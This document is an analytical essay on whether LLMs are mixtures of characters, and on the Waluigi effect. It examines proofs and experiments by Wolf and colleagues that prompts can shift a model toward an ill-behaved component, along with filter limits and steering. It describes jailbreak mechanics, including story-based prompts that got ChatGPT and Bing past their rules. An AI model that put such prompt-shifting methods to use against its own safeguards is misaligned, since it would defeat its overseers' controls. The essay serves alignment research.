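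Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study a similar question about reputation in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. A long-lived player is either committed to one way of acting or free to act in her own interest, and a series of opponents, who each play only once, try to work out which type she is. If they see her actions perfectly and the committed type never varies, one deviation reveals her type for good. If they see only noisy signals, any signal can follow any action, so no single deviation settles the matter, which corresponds to a slip rate above zero. But a self-interested player keeps making small deviations, and her opponents almost surely learn her type in the end, unless the behaviour she is imitating would have been in her interest anyway. Likewise, no single piece of evidence rules out the secret croissant-lover, but that character can't stay hidden forever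 at a fixed reveal rate. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should let the uncertainty about types renew itself, and they cite earlier models in which a player's type can change over time, as Bob's does if he can turn or reform.

### Text from outside the model

The martingale argument applies only to text the model samples from its own predictions. On average, such text leaves the hidden character's probability unchanged, although the probability may move a long way in any one conversation. Text inserted from a user, a developer or a document may not match the model's predictions, so it can move the probability steadily in one direction.

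In the sincere Bob's voice, 44 compliant sentences cancel one lapse whether the model writes them or a developer inserts them into the context. A few deviant sentences in the same voice have the opposite effect. This assumes that the model treats the inserted sentences as Bob's own. A user's messages work less directly, as evidence about the kind of story Bob is in. If Alice announces that the breakfast tyranny has fallen, the story probably had a tyranny in it, which favours the secret croissant-lover. He also has less reason to go on pretending, so his reveal rate rises too. Nardo explains jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's rules, in a similar way. He argues that the user is treating the chatbot as people in fiction treat a badly behaved one, rather than corrupting a well-behaved character.

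The same method could bring a compliant character back. One commenter suggested that a user could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot friendly again by congratulating it on fooling its creators with a show of hostility. Another used a story to get ChatGPT to answer a question it would normally refuse. ChatGPT warned in its answer that the act was illegal, then refused the next request even though the story had continued. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim that the compliant character disappears after a single lapse, but one conversation is weak evidence, and Nardo replied that a better-constructed story would have worked.

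Nardo's evidence for permanence comes from a list of conversations in which Bing's chatbot became rude or rebellious and, according to Nardo, never switched back to being polite. But the list was a collection of bad behaviour, so it was less likely to include conversations in which the chatbot was briefly rude and then recovered. The model also didn't write the users' replies, and an argument with an angry user may keep a chatbot hostile when it would otherwise have become polite again. Another commenter thought that Microsoft might have just trained the model badly. To test for permanence, a researcher would have to start from a lapse, let the model continue many times without further provocation, and count how often it recovered.

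## What do the behaviour expectation bounds prove?

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) use a framework they call *behaviour expectation bounds* to calculate how much inserted text it takes to shift a mixture to one of its characters. They credit Nardo and Andreas with the idea that a language model is a superposition of characters. A peer-reviewed version by Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) appeared under the same title at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

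The main theorem concerns a model with a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. If the two parts write differently enough, and the ill-behaved part misbehaves after every prompt, then some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. That prompt may be only a few sentences long, even if the ill-behaved part starts with a tiny weight. The theorem depends on these conditions, which people often leave out when they read it as proof that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a positive probability.

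### The score and the mixture

The framework uses a scoring function, B, that rates each sentence on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness or honesty, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's *expected score* is the average score of the sentences it might write next after a given prompt, weighted by their probability. For example, if the next sentence has a 90% chance of scoring +1 and a 10% chance of scoring −1, the expected score is 0.8.

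Wolf and colleagues grant that real behaviour is harder to score than this, because sentences can be ambiguous and some faults show only over a longer passage. Their results also cover only the first sentence of the model's reply. The same mathematics would work for paragraphs instead of sentences, but the numbers would change.

The model's distribution over texts, P, is a mixture of two components:

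P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the prior weight of P₋. The argument for this equation is that a model learns from many sources of text, each with its own distribution. We can sort the sources into two groups by how well-behaved they are and combine the distributions in each group, so a single component can contain many characters.

As with the couple's holiday letters, the weights apply to whole texts. If s is the prompt and t is the next sentence, the model's prediction is

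P(t | s) = w × P₋(t | s) + (1 − w) × P₊(t | s)

where w is the weight of the ill-behaved component after the prompt:

w = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s))

This is Bayes' rule, which looks more familiar in terms of odds:

w/(1 − w) = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If α is one in a million and the prompt is a million times as probable from P₋ as from P₊, the odds become even. The calculation for the two Bobs had the same form but assumed fixed lapse rates and independent acts. Wolf and colleagues assume neither, so the probabilities their components assign can depend on the preceding text.

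### The conditions on the components

Four numbers describe the components:

- γ is a ceiling on the score of P₋. After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, which must be below zero.
- β is a floor on the evidence that P₋ provides when it is writing. Each new sentence gives, on average, more than β nats of evidence that the writer is P₋ and not P₊, however many sentences came before.
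- β′ is a ceiling on the evidence in the other direction. When P₊ is writing, each new sentence gives, on average, less than β′ nats of evidence that the writer is P₊.
- σ limits how much the evidence varies between texts. Over n sentences, the variance of the total evidence is less than nσ².

β and β′ both bound a KL divergence between the two components, but with the components in opposite orders. The main theorem needs only α, β and γ.

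The condition on γ excludes most pretenders. If every compliant sentence scores +1 and every deviant one −1, the croissant-lover with a reveal rate of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.8. To score below zero, as the condition requires, a character has to misbehave more than half the time. If the compliant character's slip rate is 0.001, one deviant act by such a character cancels at most about nine compliant acts, compared with 44 for the croissant-lover. The theorem's ill-behaved component is therefore more like a character that misbehaves openly than like Nardo's hidden character.

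A pretender who gives up the pretence after one lapse comes closer to meeting the condition, but still fails it as stated because it behaves well after a prompt that contains no lapse. However, the proof only uses the score of P₋ after the particular prompt it constructs, so it would also work for this pretender as long as that prompt contained a lapse.

### The proof of the main theorem

Theorem 1 is that, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of

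n = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. The logarithms are natural ones, and the proof takes three steps:

1. The evidence from a text is the sum of the evidence from its sentences. If P₋ writes n sentences, they give more than nβ nats of evidence on average. At least one such text must give as much as the average, and we take that text as the prompt. It is more than e^(βn) times as probable from P₋ as from P₊.
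2. The prompt multiplies the odds for P₋ by that same factor. The weight that remains for P₊, which is 1 − w, is therefore less than e^(−βn)/α, and it shrinks towards zero as the prompt gets longer.
3. The model's expected score is the weighted average of the two components' scores. These can differ by at most 2, because every score lies between −1 and +1, so the model scores at most 2(1 − w) more than P₋ does. Since P₋ scores at most γ, the model scores less than γ + 2e^(−βn)/α.

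The last term falls to ε when n is (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 2). Wolf and colleagues have log 4 in place of log 2 because they use a slightly looser bound in the final step.

The table below gives the prompt length in sentences for ε = 0.1. Its smallest prior weight, α, is e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion), so log 1/α is 20.

| β (nats per sentence) | α = 1% | α = one in a million | α = two in a billion |
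|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.37 | 23 | 48 | 65 |
| 0.014 | about 590 | about 1,240 | about 1,680 |

A smaller prior weight α offers little protection, because the formula contains only its logarithm. Reducing α a millionfold adds less than one sentence to the prompt needed when β is 20, and about three when β is 5. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, but at these values of β the limit would have to be a few sentences.

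The length is inversely proportional to β, so it depends much more on how different the two components are. A near-perfect mimic has a very small β, so the length is large. The last two rows of the table use the β values for the secret croissant-lover, with reveal rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and a slip rate of 0.001 for the sincere Bob.

For these two pretenders, the table shows how long the weight takes to shift, but the model's behaviour wouldn't become very bad. After 1,680 sentences, the model would have become a character who behaves well 99% of the time.

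The lengths in the table are also sufficient but not always necessary. The proof uses the average evidence in text generated by P₋, and most of a pretender's text is compliant. For the pretender with a reveal rate of 0.1, a user who inserted only deviant sentences would need 6 sentences instead of 65, since each gives 4.61 nats of evidence.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues let the floor on the average evidence decline as the prompt gets longer, provided that the total evidence still grows without limit. If the kth sentence gives at least 5/√k nats, for example, a prior weight of two in a billion takes 10 sentences to overcome instead of 5. But if the evidence started at 5 nats and halved with each sentence, the total would never exceed 10 nats, and the same method would give no guarantee for that prior weight, whose log 1/α is about 20.

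### Random prompts and filtered replies

Theorem 1 shows that a suitable prompt exists but not that such prompts are common. Theorem 5 adds the limit on variance and shows that most long texts by P₋ would work. A text drawn at random from P₋ succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it has more sentences than both of these numbers:

- (2/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)
- 4σ²/(β²δ)

The upper expression is twice the length in Theorem 1. The lower one allows for texts that give less evidence than average. In their main experiment, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 20 and σ² at 50. If log 1/α is 20 and both δ and ε are 0.1, the expressions come to about 2.4 and 5 sentences, so at least 90% of six-sentence texts would succeed. Elsewhere they report that σ may be as large as β. If it is, the lower expression rises to 40 sentences.

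However, there is no known way to extract the true P₋ from a model, so nobody can sample from it. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained model in its place.

A developer could respond by having the model write several replies and sending only the one with the best score. According to Theorem 4, choosing from k replies adds only (log k)/β sentences to the prompt needed to defeat this filter. For 100 replies, that is about a quarter of a sentence when β is 20 and about one sentence when β is 5. The filter fails only if all 100 replies come from P₋, so the weight of P₊ has to be about 100 times smaller, and each extra sentence in the prompt reduces it by a factor of e^β.

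This proof has a gap, because it treats the best of 100 replies from P₋ as if it were a typical one. Suppose P₋ writes a good reply 10% of the time, which gives it an expected score of −0.8. Even if P₋ has all the weight, there is a 99.997% chance that at least one of 100 replies is good, and the filter will choose a good one. The result holds only if P₋ writes good replies so rarely that none is likely to appear among the 100. A pretender writes good replies most of the time, so this kind of filter should work well against one.

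### The cost of compliant text

The prompts considered so far start from an empty context. In practice, a developer's preamble usually comes first. Theorem 2 covers a preamble of m sentences that the well-behaved component might have written. Wolf and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over such preambles, a prompt of this length is enough:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)m + (σ/β)√(m/δ) + 1

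The part in brackets is the length from Theorem 1. The next term is the extra length needed to offset the preamble. Each preamble sentence provides at most β′ nats of evidence for P₊ on average, and each sentence sampled from P₋ cancels at least β. The square-root term allows for preambles that provide more evidence than average.

The final 1 accounts for an ill-behaved sentence at the start of the prompt. The two components may produce similar text on neutral subjects, so Theorem 2 requires them to differ by β only after such a sentence. It also assumes that every ill-behaved sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊.

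With the estimates β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50, and with δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence preamble raises the sufficient length of the attack from 2 sentences to 21, but no preamble of fixed length rules the attack out.

Theorem 3 extends this to conversations, where the model's own replies have the same effect as a preamble. In Wolf and colleagues' example, a user asks for a racist statement and the model refuses. The refusal stays in the context as evidence for the well-behaved component. If the model gives five replies of three sentences each, the user needs about 50 sentences in total to be sure of success under the same assumptions.

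This calculation assumes the replies come from P₊, as they usually will at the start of a conversation. It is consistent with the earlier result that a model's own text leaves the hidden character's probability unchanged on average, because that average also includes the rare replies from P₋.

### Whether β′/β supports Nardo's asymmetry

The ratio β′/β is the number of sentences from the ill-behaved component that the guarantee requires for each compliant sentence already in the context. If one deviant sentence outweighed many compliant ones, we would expect this ratio to be far below one, at least for a component that usually misbehaves. Wolf and colleagues put it at 1.5 in their main experiment and give a range of 2 to 3 elsewhere in the paper, so their guarantee requires more ill-behaved sentences than compliant ones.

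So the theorem doesn't imply that one deviant sentence outweighs many compliant ones, but the figures don't show the reverse. The ratio β′/β can exceed one even when evidence accumulates faster in favour of the ill-behaved component, because β is a lower bound and β′ an upper bound. The example of the two Bobs shows that the framework allows Nardo's asymmetry. The average rate of evidence is 0.37 nats when the pretender is writing and 0.10 when the sincere Bob is, so β′/β could be as low as about 0.27.

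We should expect a ratio near one for an openly bad component. Suppose the well-behaved component misbehaves in one sentence out of 1,000 and the ill-behaved one behaves well in one out of 1,000. Each sentence then gives about 6.9 nats of evidence for the component that usually writes that kind of sentence, so one deviant sentence exactly cancels one compliant sentence. Nardo's asymmetry requires a hidden character that also writes a lot of compliant text.

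The way Wolf and colleagues measured the ratio is a more serious problem. They used Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023, as a stand-in for P₊. For P₋, they fine-tuned a copy on statements that show the opposite of some desirable behaviour. The statements came from a collection by Perez and colleagues, which has 500 good and 500 bad examples for each of more than 100 behaviours. The main results are for agreeableness.

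To estimate β and β′, Wolf and colleagues sampled texts of various lengths from the ill-behaved model. They had that model write 64 eight-token continuations of each text and compared the probability of these continuations under the two models. The average evidence for the ill-behaved model stayed between about 20 and 30 nats as the texts got longer, so they took 20 as β and 30 as β′.

In Theorem 2, however, β′ limits the evidence in text that the *well-behaved* component writes, because that component writes the preamble. Wolf and colleagues' appendix describes samples from the ill-behaved model only. Their β and β′ are therefore the minimum and maximum of a single set of measurements, so β′/β can't be less than one. The experiment would have given a ratio above one whether or not Nardo's asymmetry exists.

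The estimate of σ² also comes from 30 texts sampled from the ill-behaved model. These texts suit Theorem 5, which concerns random texts generated by P₋, but not Theorem 2. To measure the real exchange rate, Wolf and colleagues would have had to sample text from the chat model and calculate how improbable it was under the ill-behaved one, which they don't report doing.

### How large β is

A β of 20 means that a typical eight-token continuation by the ill-behaved model was hundreds of millions of times less probable under the chat model than under the ill-behaved model itself. A whole sentence is usually longer and could give even more evidence. β was a little over half as large for another behaviour, opposition to immigration.

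Some of this evidence may reflect style rather than behaviour, because the KL divergence counts every difference in wording and a model fine-tuned on short statements may also write differently from a chatbot. Wolf and colleagues have some evidence that behaviour matters. The divergence between the two models was lower when the text began with neutral material, and it rose to about 20 again once they added an ill-behaved sentence.

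They also tested whether likelihoods can separate good statements from bad ones. They fine-tuned one copy of an earlier LLaMA model on good statements and another on bad ones, then classified each statement by which copy gave it the higher probability. Across 100 behaviours, accuracy was typically above 95%. For the desire to acquire data, it was 80% with the smaller of two models and 95% with the larger. The relevant difference is therefore present in the probabilities, but these results don't measure how much of the 20 nats comes from it.

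### The experiment with longer prompts

Wolf and colleagues then tested whether prompts sampled from an ill-behaved model would change the behaviour of Llama 2 13B chat. In this experiment, the chat model represented the whole mixture, P, rather than P₊.

The framework predicts that, as the prompt gets longer, the KL divergence from P₋ to the model should start near log 1/α, fall by about β with each sentence, and level off near zero after about (log 1/α)/β sentences. By then, the model should be writing almost exactly as P₋ does. A line fitted to the first three sentences put this levelling-off point at about three sentences.

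The framework also limits the share of good replies after n sentences to at most

1/(1 + e^(βn − log 1/α))

If log 1/α were 21 and β were 7, the turning point would also be 3. The limit would then be 99.9% after two sentences, 50% after three and 0.1% after four.

To check the behaviour itself, Wolf and colleagues sampled ten prompts of at least ten sentences each. They collected 32 replies from the chat model after each sentence of each prompt, and judged by hand whether each reply's first sentence was good or bad. The share of good replies fell as the prompts got longer, at about the predicted length. Putting the model's default aligning prompt first delayed the fall by about one sentence.

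The agreement between the predicted and actual lengths only modestly supports the theory, because the prediction came from the chat model's own probabilities after the same kind of prompt. Once those probabilities nearly match the ill-behaved model's, the replies should match too, whether or not the chat model is a mixture. Only the shape of the decline tests the theory independently, and a straight line through the first few points of a falling curve is weak evidence for the predicted shape.

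The two experiments also fit together awkwardly. When Wolf and colleagues measured β, they gave the chat model text from an ill-behaved model, and it kept behaving well. In the later experiment, it began behaving badly after about three sentences. The results differed because the statements used to train the two ill-behaved models were laid out differently. Wolf and colleagues chose the layout for measuring β because the chat model could resist the resulting text, which it had to do to stand in for P₊. They chose the layout for the later experiment because the chat model could not resist the text it produced.

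In the theory, long enough text from the true P₋ always shifts the mixture. The text that failed to shift the chat model may not have resembled any component with appreciable weight in the model's mixture. If so, the β of 20 doesn't describe the chat model's components, and we can't use it to predict how long a prompt has to be to shift the model. The later experiment's estimates of β are more relevant, and they are lower, at roughly 5 to 10.

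### The conjecture about feedback training

Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 13B, the base model for Meta's chat version. The base model had no feedback training, and it gave some bad replies after a single ill-behaved sentence, when the chat model still gave only good ones. The base model's estimated β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's.

Based on this comparison, "Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" conjectures that RLHF lowers α but raises β. This would make bad behaviour rarer without a prompt, but increase the effect of each ill-behaved sentence in a prompt.

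These two changes have opposite effects on the length of the prompt. If training lowers α from 1% to two in a billion and β stays at 1.5, the sufficient length rises from 6 sentences to 16. If β also rises fivefold, to 7.5, the length falls to 4. The trained model would almost never misbehave by itself, yet it would take fewer sentences than before to make it do so. This would be the Waluigi effect as Nardo formally defines it.

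Comparing the two Llama models only weakly supports the conjecture. The comparison covers two behaviours and one pair of models, and the prompts for the two models were laid out differently. The estimates of β also come from lines fitted to a few points. The chat model's β could be higher just because training narrowed its range of wording, which would make any unfamiliar text less probable under it. The chat model also didn't turn bad sooner than the untrained model in these experiments. The untrained model was already giving bad replies after one sentence, so the chat model's higher β didn't outweigh its lower α there.

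Later theoretical work makes part of the conjecture more plausible. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025), Haldar, Wang and colleagues argue that RLHF and related methods estimate the divergence between a distribution of safe or preferred text and one of harmful or less preferred text. They use this to explain why a model's internal representations separate safe prompts from harmful ones after training. A model that separates them more sharply might also respond more strongly to each ill-behaved sentence, as a higher β would imply, but it could equally use the separation to recognise and refuse harmful prompts.

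## Can any behaviour with positive probability be elicited?

The abstract of *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* states the result more broadly than Theorem 1 does. Wolf and colleagues write that, within their framework, if a model has a "finite probability" (one greater than zero) of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger that behaviour, and longer prompts make it more likely. They infer that an alignment process that weakens a behaviour without removing it isn't safe against such prompts.

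That limit matters because a language model's last step is normally a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities and never makes any of them exactly zero. Any token can therefore come next, and every finite text has a positive probability, however small. If positive probability were enough for the theorem, the theorem would apply to every behaviour of every such model.

### A behaviour that no prompt makes more likely

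A behaviour can have positive probability even if no prompt makes it more likely. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 1% chance of being bad, whatever came before it. This is like a mixture that contains only the sincere Bob, with a slip rate of 1%, and no secret croissant-lover. If a bad sentence scores −1 and any other sentence +1, the expected score of each sentence is 0.98 after every prompt, even one that contains a thousand insults.

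A second model is a mixture of two components. One, with a weight of 1%, writes only bad sentences, and the other never writes any. Both models are equally likely to start with a bad sentence, but they differ after that.

| | Independent sentences | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first sentence is bad | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the first ten sentences are all bad | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |
| Chance of another bad sentence after one bad sentence | 1% | 100% |

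If a component of weight α always misbehaves, the probability of n bad sentences in a row is at least α, however large n is. In the independent model, that probability is 0.01 to the power n. A tester who looked only at the first sentence of each text couldn't tell the two models apart.

We can still write the independent model as a mixture. Let P₋ contain the texts whose first sentence is bad and P₊ all the others, so that α is 1%. A prompt of one bad sentence raises the weight of P₋ from 1% to 100% by Bayes' rule. But the two components are identical from the second sentence on, so the next sentence still has a 1% chance of being bad. Sentences after the first give no evidence for either component, so β is zero. Theorem 1 divides by β, so it gives no prompt length here.

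No other way of splitting the model works either. A component that scores below zero after every prompt must write bad sentences more than half the time, so it has a better than even chance of writing at least 50 bad sentences in its first 100. The independent model does this with probability about 6 in 10^72. Since the component's texts are part of the model's output, its weight is at most about 1 in 10^71, and this limit falls to zero as the texts get longer.

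So the theorem depends on a persistent component, one that behaves badly after every prompt and keeps producing text that distinguishes it from the rest of the model. Real language models do respond to earlier text, and the independent model isn't meant to resemble them. But a developer who learns that a model misbehaves 1% of the time can't conclude from this number alone that a prompt could make it misbehave almost always.

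### How persistent the component has to be

The ceiling γ applies after every prompt, so the ill-behaved component must stay bad even when the prompt is a letter of condolence or a polite request for a recipe.

Wolf and colleagues' argument for the mixture doesn't establish this. Sorting the sources of the training text into two groups guarantees only that one group scores no higher than the other, so both could score well above zero. A prompt also changes the weights of the sources within a group, as it does in the whole model. If the ill-behaved group includes a rude forum with one courteous section, a long enough extract from that section will make the group's continuation courteous and raise its score above zero.

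However, the condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose 1% of Bobs start out angry. An angry Bob writes only insults, but after each sentence he has a 10% chance of calming down permanently. Calm Bobs write an insult in one sentence out of 100. The angry Bobs fail the condition on γ, because after a long polite passage they are as calm as the others. They also fail the condition on β, because the difference between the two groups shrinks to zero over time. Yet after three insults in a row, the next sentence has about a 90% chance of being another insult. For a prompt to work, one bad sentence only has to make the next one much more likely, and this can happen even when the anger is temporary.

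The condition on β can also be relaxed, as long as the total evidence still grows without limit, but the guarantee may then have little practical use. If the kth sentence adds 1/k nats of evidence, the total grows only like the logarithm of the number of sentences, and overcoming a prior weight of one in a million takes over 20 million sentences (with ε at 0.1).

No context window holds that much text. Wolf and colleagues say in a footnote that their definitions can account for a finite window by considering only texts that fit in it. This limit rarely rules out the guaranteed prompt. With a prior weight of two in a billion and ε at 0.1, the prompt fits in a window of 10,000 sentences unless β is below about 0.0024 nats. For GPT-3's window of about 100 sentences, the threshold is about 0.24 nats. Components with β below these thresholds are hard to distinguish from the well-behaved one, and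 most of them would also fail the condition on γ.

Scoring only the next sentence is less of a limitation when a persistent component has nearly all the weight, because that component will usually generate the rest of the reply too. The score is less suitable for behaviour that no single sentence shows, such as a fraud built from individually harmless statements.

The answer also depends on what we count as a behaviour. A model gives some probability to the correct 20-digit code for a safe it has never read about. But it has no component that reliably writes the code, so we should expect only prompts that already contain the code to work. Similarly, a component can consistently produce attempts at dangerous help without having the knowledge needed for them to succeed. The theorem is therefore about which of the model's existing components a prompt can bring out, and it doesn't imply that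 a prompt can give the model a new ability.

Finally, the theorem assumes that only the prompt can change the model's behaviour after training. Wolf and colleagues conclude that users can reverse "any realistic alignment process on frozen LLMs", where "frozen" means that the model's parameters no longer change. They exclude *steering*, in which a developer adds a vector to the network's internal state while it is writing. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) finds that steering can guarantee alignment under the conditions of its framework, but makes the model less helpful. The gain in alignment is proportional to the size of the vector, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square. Halving the vector halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, which favours small adjustments.

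### Whether anyone could find the prompt

The proof of Theorem 1 shows that a suitable prompt exists but does not identify it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^564 possible texts of six 20-token sentences, so nobody could try them all.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments with a substitute for P₋ are good evidence that such prompts were easy to find for Llama 2 13B chat and the two behaviours they tested. For a different model, finding such a prompt depends on how closely a substitute resembles the hidden component, and the theorem sets no limit on how much effort the search could take.

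*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for an attacker's limited budget. It represents a prompt's likely continuations as a tree and labels each branch with the probability the model assigns to it. An evaluator marks the continuations as harmful or safe, and the branch probabilities give the chance of reaching a harmful one. "Generative attack susceptibility" is the highest such chance among the prompts an attacker has found within a given budget.

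This measure separates the two models in the table. If we follow each continuation for ten sentences, the independent model has a 9.6% chance of producing a bad sentence, and a larger search budget doesn't change this. The mixture has only a 1% chance with an empty prompt, but this rises to 100% once the attacker tries a prompt with a bad sentence in it. A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better attacker might find a worse prompt and the tree covers only likely continuations.

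### Limits derived from other assumptions

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the model is a mixture of characters. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a cake recipe, and a query, which is the way of asking about it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. They consider whole replies instead of single sentences, and count a prompt as a jailbreak if the harmful replies to it have a total probability of at least p.

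They recommend a very small p, because an attacker can ask the same question about 1/p times and expect one harmful reply. By this standard, the independent model might need no special prompt. If each reply is one sentence and p is 1%, a plain request already counts as a jailbreak. Any behaviour with positive probability will eventually appear if a user can keep asking, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that some prompt makes the behaviour likely.

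Their theorem mainly assumes that safety training leaves the harmful replies possible, and that an attacker can reword the query to move the probabilities of the replies some distance ε towards the harmful region. The second assumption already contains much of the conclusion, and in the independent model ε would be zero.

Under the theorem, an attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − D × T. Suppose the probabilities of all the possible replies were chosen at random, with every combination equally likely. T is an upper limit on the chance that the chosen combination would fall in the part of the safe region more than ε from the harmful region. T is tiny if harmful replies make up a large share of the possible replies. D is the greatest factor by which training makes any combination in that part of the safe region more likely than random choice would.

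If T is one in a million and D is 10,000, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time. If D is two million, the bound is −1, which is uninformative. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds only if training doesn't concentrate models in an extremely safe area, but safety training is meant to concentrate them there. They argue that harmful replies will always outnumber the safe ones that people can write for training. Even if so, a small number of refusals can still have nearly all the probability.

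Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, use neither characters nor probabilities. They call a network *surjective* if every possible output has some input that produces it, and they prove that the usual design of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost always has this property. The core of the proof is short:

1. A layer takes a vector x and returns x + f(N(x)), where N rescales the vector to a limited size. Because N(x) is limited, f(N(x)) can't be longer than some maximum M.
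2. To produce a chosen output y, we need an x that equals y − f(N(x)).
3. The right-hand side sends every point in a large enough ball back into the same ball. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the x we need.

Stacking such layers preserves the property, so safety training can't remove it. But in the proof, the attacker can input any vectors, whereas a user can only choose tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens offers only 50,000 of the infinitely many possible vectors at each position. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems don't directly cover attacks through prompts. A network could in principle behave like the independent model on every sequence of real tokens and still be surjective. They also point out that a suitable input may be infeasible to find, and that surjectivity doesn't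 imply capability, since a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective too.

### Filters, removal and other ways out

Theorem 4 covers a developer who picks the best of several replies from the same model, but not a separate program that reads the prompt or the reply and can block it. A filter that always sent a fixed refusal would be perfectly safe, so any limit on filters has to concern how much useful output they let through or how much computing they can do.

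*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Ball and colleagues, who used cryptography to construct cases in which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, although a more powerful model can. These worst cases don't show how often ordinary harmful requests would get past a filter.

Dutt and colleagues also tested several filters on a range of current models. As they gave the filters more attempts, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weaker evidence for a permanent floor than it appears, because they identified harm by keywords and so could have counted warnings about a danger as harmful. A better filter wouldn't remove those cases. Their filters also chose among the model's own replies, so they could fail whenever all the replies were bad.

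The theorem requires α to be above zero, so removing the ill-behaved component altogether would also avoid its conclusion. Dutt and colleagues argue that common training methods can't do this because they are *support-preserving*, meaning that every output possible before training remains possible afterwards. Su and colleagues attribute this to RLHF's penalty on the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. The best solution under this penalty multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward and is never zero.

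But a model can lose the persistent component even if every output remains possible. The independent model, for example, can write any number of bad sentences in a row but has no component that tends to do so. Training has to remove the link between one bad sentence and the next.

The KL penalty isn't a large obstacle to removing a rare component either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest average reward that training can gain for a given KL divergence from the original model, but deleting a component of weight α produces a divergence of at most log 1/(1 − α) nats. For a weight of 1%, this is about 0.01 nats. The bound is higher after a prompt that favours the component. If the prompt has raised its weight to 99%, deleting it can produce a divergence of up to 4.6 nats.

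Su and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback. For harmful requests, they compared the new model with the old model's reply to a safer version of the request. Adding this change to the training lowered the average success rate of known attacks from 42% to 37% on one benchmark and from 28% to 21% on another. However, the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 6.8 to 6.6. The gains are modest and don't show whether any component disappeared.

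*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that "alignment impossibility" theorems suggest it may be impossible to remove specific behaviours without harming general capabilities. Theorem 1 doesn't support this, because it doesn't involve general capability. The loss of helpfulness from steering is more relevant evidence, but it concerns a different method.

A model could also keep an ill-behaved component but stop treating the context as evidence about its own character. It might treat a series of insults as text the user had pasted in, or as a mistake to correct, and reply as politely as before. A developer could encourage this by training the model on conversations in which a good reply follows a bad one. Bayes' rule applied to a fixed mixture would then no longer describe the model's replies, and the proof would fail at the step where the prompt shifts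 the weights.

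## Is a mixture over characters the right description of a model?

The calculation for the two Bobs and the behaviour expectation bounds both begin by writing a model as a weighted sum of characters. In a comment under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo noted that the same model can be split into characters in more than one way, which makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". Nardo compared the problem to one in quantum mechanics, where physicists can also write a single state as a sum in many ways, and planned to write about possible solutions.

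### One model, many splits

Suppose a model writes two-sentence texts in which each sentence is either compliant or deviant. Both sentences are compliant 92.5% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 2.5% of the time. If each character's sentences are independent, every row of this table describes a pair of characters that produces exactly these probabilities.

| Slip rate (c) | Reveal rate (h) | Prior weight (α) | Chance that the hidden character is writing, after one deviant sentence | Chance that the next sentence is deviant too |
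|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 61% | 6.6% | 81% | 50% |
| 2% | 80% | 3.8% | 62% | 50% |

After a deviant sentence, the compliant character has no chance of being the writer in the top row but a 38% chance in the bottom row. The model's next sentence is the same in both cases, so whether the compliant character has been ruled out depends on the choice of row and is not a fact about the model.

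Longer texts would help tell the two rows apart, because three consecutive deviant sentences have a probability of 1.25% in the top row and about 2% in the bottom one. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that only one split is possible if texts can be any length and each character lapses at a fixed rate, independently in each sentence. But realistic characters react to what has already happened, and without independence more than one split is possible again. The splits range from treating the whole model as a single character to giving every possible text its own character, who writes only that text. With that last split, Bayes' rule works perfectly because each new word rules out the characters whose text it doesn't match, but "character" then means no more than "text".

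This doesn't affect some results, such as Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues, which requires only one split that meets its conditions. Other splits may have different values of α and β, but the model's score after a prompt doesn't depend on which split is used to describe it. Wolf and colleagues accordingly call their split "one analyzable choice". Nardo's claim that a lapse removes the sincere character is more vulnerable, because it requires a split that corresponds to something real in the model. The same is true of any claim that a model misbehaved *because* a hidden character took over.

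### What could fix the split

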